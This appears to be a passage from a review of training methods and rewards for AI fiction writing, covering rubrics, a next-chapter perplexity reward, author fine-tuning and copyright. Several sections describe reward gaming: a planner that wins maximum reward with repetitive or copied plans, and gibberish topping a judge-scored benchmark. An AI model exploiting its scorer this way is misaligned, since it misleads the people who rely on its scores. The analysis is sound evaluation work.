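The three judges preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had picked the trained model 70.5% of the time regardless of the pair, they would have agreed on about 38%, so they were responding to something in the stories. They preferred the trained model less often on each specific question, from 61.5% of the time for coherence to 66.5% for creativity.

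This is good evidence that a model can improve its stories without human preference data. But the readers didn't compare the curriculum method with the fixed rubric or with comparisons alone, so they can't confirm that the curriculum caused the improvement.

The original model is also easy to beat. In one published example, the prompt asks for a first date on which a former hacker criticises the other person's phone-unlock pattern. The original model's story repeats, word for word, several sentences about how banning a card from a game resembles a security patch. The trained model's story doesn't repeat itself and gives the other person more dialogue. But it ends with the narrator explaining what the evening taught him about security work, "learning to build something stronger", even though one of the judge's 13 criteria is whether the conclusion moralises. A model of this size may not judge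 that criterion accurately enough for training to correct the problem.

Training a small model also didn't make it as good as a bigger one. On FictionBench, the trained 4-billion-parameter model won 40.0% of comparisons with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and 27.9% with the untrained 14-billion-parameter model, up from 12.1% and 1.8% before training. When Motwani and colleagues applied the method to other sizes, the smallest model beat its own untrained version in 54.6% of comparisons, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in 75.2%. They take this as a sign that the method could work even better on the largest models. It might, since better judges should have a larger gap to exploit, but a leading model makes fewer mistakes as obvious as repeating a paragraph, and it may be unable to detect its remaining faults.

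### A rubric for each request

A fixed list of 13 criteria applies the same standards to the heist and the workshop novella. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a new rubric for each request. The model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the text, merges them into five to eight, and then describes what writing in each score range would look like. For the heist, one quality might be whether the reader can follow the plan well enough to enjoy seeing it go wrong.

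The policy receives the rubric along with the request, and the same rubric determines the reward. This should help the policy associate its reward with particular qualities. After training, a separate small model writes a rubric for each new request, so the user doesn't have to.

On WritingBench, scored here from 0 to 1, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's overall score from 0.681 to 0.863 and its literature and art score from 0.64 to 0.84. Its overall score was higher than those of much larger models, including Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.788. Qwen3-32B had written the rubrics, supplied the example answers and scored the smaller model's attempts during training. Building rubrics in several stages gave a score 0.097 higher than asking for one directly.

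The evaluation here closely resembles the training setup. WritingBench scores each text against criteria written for that request, and its evaluator is a Qwen model, like the policy and the scorer. A policy that receives a list of likely criteria has an obvious advantage on such a test. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, gibberish received the highest score on this same benchmark. Zhao and colleagues also checked their results with four language-model judges and four human experts, and report that the improvements held up across evaluators. For fiction, a useful next test would be to show ordinary readers stories written with and without a rubric, but no criteria, and ask which they would rather keep reading.

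## Using published books as the training signal

Most rewards for fiction use a person, a rubric or another model to score a story. A trainer can skip that judgment by treating published fiction as evidence of good writing and rewarding a model for getting closer to it. An author and an editor have already revised the published text, and it stays the same throughout training, so the model can't raise its score by finding phrases that a judge overrates.

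### Planning the chapter the author wrote

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, turned this idea into a reward for planning. They use two copies of one model: a planner, which learns, and a writer, which stays frozen. For each chapter of a real novel, a training step goes like this:

1. The planner receives notes: a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one.
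2. It reasons about the notes and writes a more detailed plan for the next chapter.
3. Software measures how well the writer predicts the author's actual next chapter, with the plan and without it.
4. The planner earns a reward if the plan improved the prediction.

The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the words of a text higher probabilities:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan) × 100%

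Suppose the writer's perplexity on the real chapter is 20 with the notes alone and 19.7 with the plan added, a 1.5% improvement. Perplexity is an average per token, so this small improvement compounds over the length of a chapter. Chapters in this dataset run to about 2,500 tokens, so the plan makes the whole chapter more than 10¹⁶ times as probable.

The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 for 1% to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. The plan in the example therefore gets 0.9. GRPO compares 16 plans for each chapter. The low first threshold matters early in training because the average plan made the prediction slightly worse before training began.

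A planner that had memorized a novel could earn the full reward by copying the next chapter into its plan. To make this unlikely, Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels published in 2024 or later, such as Richard Osman's *We Solve Murders*. Twenty-two supplied the 1,004 training chapters, and four were used for the final test.

### Twenty pairs of chapters

People who work in creative writing compared chapters by four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version wrote without a plan, one used plans from an untrained planner, and one used plans from the trained planner. The fourth also had no planner, but Gurung and Lapata had fine-tuned it directly on the novels' chapters. Each comparison between two versions covered 20 pairs, five chapters from each test novel, with one judgment per pair.

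Excluding ties, people preferred the trained planner's chapters to the fine-tuned model's 90% of the time, to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to the untrained planner's 64.7% of the time. The fine-tuned model did poorly because it kept repeating itself, probably from overfitting to so few books.

Only the comparison with the untrained planner isolates the effect of the reward. The 64.7% win rate comes from 11 wins and 6 losses, with 3 ties excluded, and two equally good planners would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Across 60 pairs from three of the comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with people's preferences, so it only weakly predicts what they liked.

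Gurung and Lapata report that the benefit was largest in science fiction and fantasy. The table shows the average improvement in perplexity and, calculated from their percentages, the number of pairs the trained planner won and lost. Some novels count towards more than one genre.

| Genre | Improvement, untrained planner | Improvement, trained planner | Trained planner against no plan | Trained against untrained planner |
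|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% | 5–0 | 3–1 |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% | 4–4 | 6–4 |
| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% | 2–2 | 3–2 |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% | 6–2 | 5–3 |

The science-fiction result comes from five chapters of a single novel. In fantasy, readers were evenly split between the trained planner and no plan, and training raised the perplexity score less than in any other genre. Genres may really differ, but this experiment is far too small to detect it.

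The published plans for one chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls* raise a different worry, that a repetitive plan can earn the maximum reward. In the chapter, girls in a home for unwed mothers cast a spell on their doctor. The untrained planner wrote some garbled text and then a usable outline, and the improvement was 1.50%. The trained planner's summary has the chapter jump forward to the heroine's reunion with her daughter, then says repeatedly that the chapter ends with "a sense of closure". Its improvement was 2.58%, enough for the maximum reward.

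The trained planner may have scored well by copying from the notes. Training cut the share of three-word sequences in its output that didn't appear in the notes from 60.7% to 29.8%. Repeating the right names and facts just before the writer model starts could help that model predict the real chapter, even if the plan as a whole makes little sense. Readers still preferred the resulting chapters more often than not, so the copying may be useful, but it isn't much like an author working out what should happen next.

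### Other ways to reward a likely text

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a similar idea on a wider range of tasks, rewarding models for reasoning that made a known good answer more probable. On long answers that no program can check, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing and the models did only as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. Gurung and Lapata's planner can't drop its reasoning in this way, because the writer is frozen and only a better plan increases the reward. But freezing the writer also means that its prose never improves.

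Other researchers have built on the same principle. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reuses the next-chapter task and reward for latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal numbers instead of in words. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) starts from a finished text and works backwards to reasoning that could have led to it. Repeating the original experiment exactly is harder because copyright prevented Gurung and Lapata from releasing their dataset or trained models.

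### Fine-tuning on one author's books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 samples of work by the author they were imitating, a description of the author's style, and a detailed description of the content of a real passage by that author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

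The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the books of a different living author. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's words. They kept the test passage out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. They judged either overall quality or closeness to the author's style. An odds ratio above 1 means readers favored the AI.

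| Readers | AI version | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: chose AI | Style: odds ratio | Style: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which counts the same preference twice. At 58%, those odds are 1.38 and 0.72, and the ratio is about 1.9. The same relationship gives the percentages for the prompted models. The trained writers therefore modestly preferred the fine-tuned excerpts for quality, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%.

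*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives higher figures for the same reversal. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI text in 62% afterwards. These figures match 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, so they are probably based on the majority verdict for each pair rather than on individual choices.

Pangram, an AI-detection tool, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning on an author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with the $25,000 the trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't cover the work of turning the raw text into a book.

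### Why the experts changed their minds

Among the prompted excerpts, the more strongly Pangram identified a text as AI, the less likely trained writers were to choose it. The effect was much weaker among general readers. After fine-tuning, the effect largely disappeared, presumably because few excerpts still had the traits that trained writers disliked.

Clichés were one such habit. Their density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection and the experts' choices before fine-tuning, and for 1.3% afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. Including two other measures of style raised the share before fine-tuning to only about a quarter, so the experts were mostly reacting to something these measures don't capture. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, the experts focused on narrative voice, characters' inner lives and syntax when they explained their choices in writing, while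 general readers tended to mention flow and clarity.

Across the 30 authors, the amount of training text made almost no difference to how popular the imitations were, though the team could use 22 books by Haruki Murakami and only two by Tony Tulathimutte. The model had probably already learned a great deal about literary prose in pretraining, since two books can hardly teach a model to write good prose from scratch. Fine-tuning then probably replaced the style that post-training had given it.

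Comparisons of models before and after post-training support the same conclusion. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base and post-trained versions of the same models continue identical openings, and reports that post-training moved the continuations away from human writing. Li and colleagues' study of flattened narratives found that post-training narrowed stories in all three kinds of fiction tested, with the largest gap for professional literary fiction.

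If this is right, some of the weakness of AI prose comes from how companies train assistants, and better post-training could fix it. But the imitation experiment didn't include a base model, so it didn't test this directly. Li and colleagues also found that some of the flattening they measured was present before post-training began.

Fine-tuning doesn't always help this much. *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026) compared ways of matching an author's style without changing a text's meaning. Human raters gave a light form of fine-tuning 49.5 for Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and 57.2 for *1984*, compared with 42.5 and 54.5 for prompting with examples. Several methods that directly adjust a model's internal numbers scored higher than both.

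The comparison with human writers also favoured the AI in some respects. Each fine-tuned model had learned from all of an author's available books, while the human writers worked from 20 excerpts. Each model contributed one excerpt, and GPT-4o corrected its grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips before anyone judged it. The team also regenerated the occasional excerpt that left out required content. These steps would be reasonable in publishing, but they mean readers didn't see a random sample of the models' writing.

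### What the author had already decided

Passing for a prize-winning author in this experiment doesn't show that a model can write a prize-winning novel, because the author had already done two of the hardest parts. The author had created the voice, and the description of the passage specified what happened, to whom and in what order. Gurung and Lapata's planner likewise received a synopsis of the chapter it was planning.

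A model fine-tuned on the novella about the late father's workshop and its author's other books might describe a drawer of chisels so well that experts prefer its version to a human imitator's. But the test doesn't require the model to decide that the story should be about tools, or to invent a way of writing that the author hasn't used. An imitation of Murakami also depends on Murakami having developed his style. A model could perhaps combine several authors' work into something new, but testing that would need a different experiment.

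Readers' ratings of short excerpts also don't show whether a whole novel is consistent. A 100,000-word novel is as long as 222 excerpts of 450 words, and readers could like every excerpt even if the murderer's name changed halfway through the book. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested couldn't sustain a long narrative without human help, although they expect later models to manage it. When Gurung and Lapata used whole chapters in early tests, people always preferred the real chapter to the model's.

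### One right answer, chosen by the market

The next-chapter reward treats the author's chapter as the only correct one. If the son in the workshop novella keeps his father's tools, a plan in which he gives them to a neighbour will probably receive no reward, even if it would have made a better story.

This can also make a model more conventional than the books it learns from. Suppose sons in such novels keep the tools 60% of the time and sell them 40%, and the notes don't reveal which will happen. Imitation would teach a model to write both versions in roughly those proportions. But if a matching plan scores 0.9 and any other plan scores 0, a model that always has the son keep the tools averages 0.54, while one that always has him sell them averages 0.36. The best policy is therefore to have him keep them every time, unless the trainer adds something like the diversity weighting described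 earlier. Giving the model a synopsis that settles the big decisions limits this problem to smaller ones.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses published work less literally. Its method learns to write rubrics that score expert texts, including prize-winning fiction, above the output of current models. Many different stories could score well on such a rubric. The method assumes the expert text is better, but the trained writers' preference for excerpts from fine-tuned models suggests that this won't always be true. A rubric might then reward signs of human authorship that have little to do with quality, as some story reward models seem to have done.

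Publication isn't a pure measure of quality. Publishers choose books partly for what they expect to sell, and Gurung and Lapata chose among the published ones by popularity, critical acclaim and whether a study-guide website had summarized them. Such selection can be useful. A trainer who wants stories for people who have had a bad week can pick comic novels and cosy mysteries instead of prizewinners, although the books don't record whether those readers felt any better.

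### Memory and copyright

Some of the ability that fine-tuning uncovers may be memorization. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained three leading models to expand plot summaries into full text, much as Chakrabarty and colleagues had done with descriptions of excerpts. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data, including verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from books by over 30 unrelated authors.

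Copying probably doesn't explain the readers' preferences in the imitation study. Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap between the AI excerpts and the original passages, and they replaced the few excerpts that repeated the author's words. But the checks they describe cover only the target author's work, so they could miss a sentence copied from another writer's novel. Anyone using this method to train a model would need to search a much larger collection of books to catch such copying.

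The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, no US court had settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission, although two California judges had ruled for developers on different grounds. The first appeals ruling, in September 2026, went against a developer, but Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that it concerned a legal search tool that writes no new text. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, described in The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), leaves open claims about AI outputs and future conduct.

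Fine-tuning on a single author's books may be harder to defend legally than general training. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that it shouldn't count as fair use when the purpose is to imitate that author, because the imitations could replace the author's own books in the market. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that, under EU standards, fine-tuning on particular works makes infringement more plausible. A trainer can license books or use ones whose copyright has expired, but most books in the second group are about a century old, and a model that imitated them closely would sound dated.
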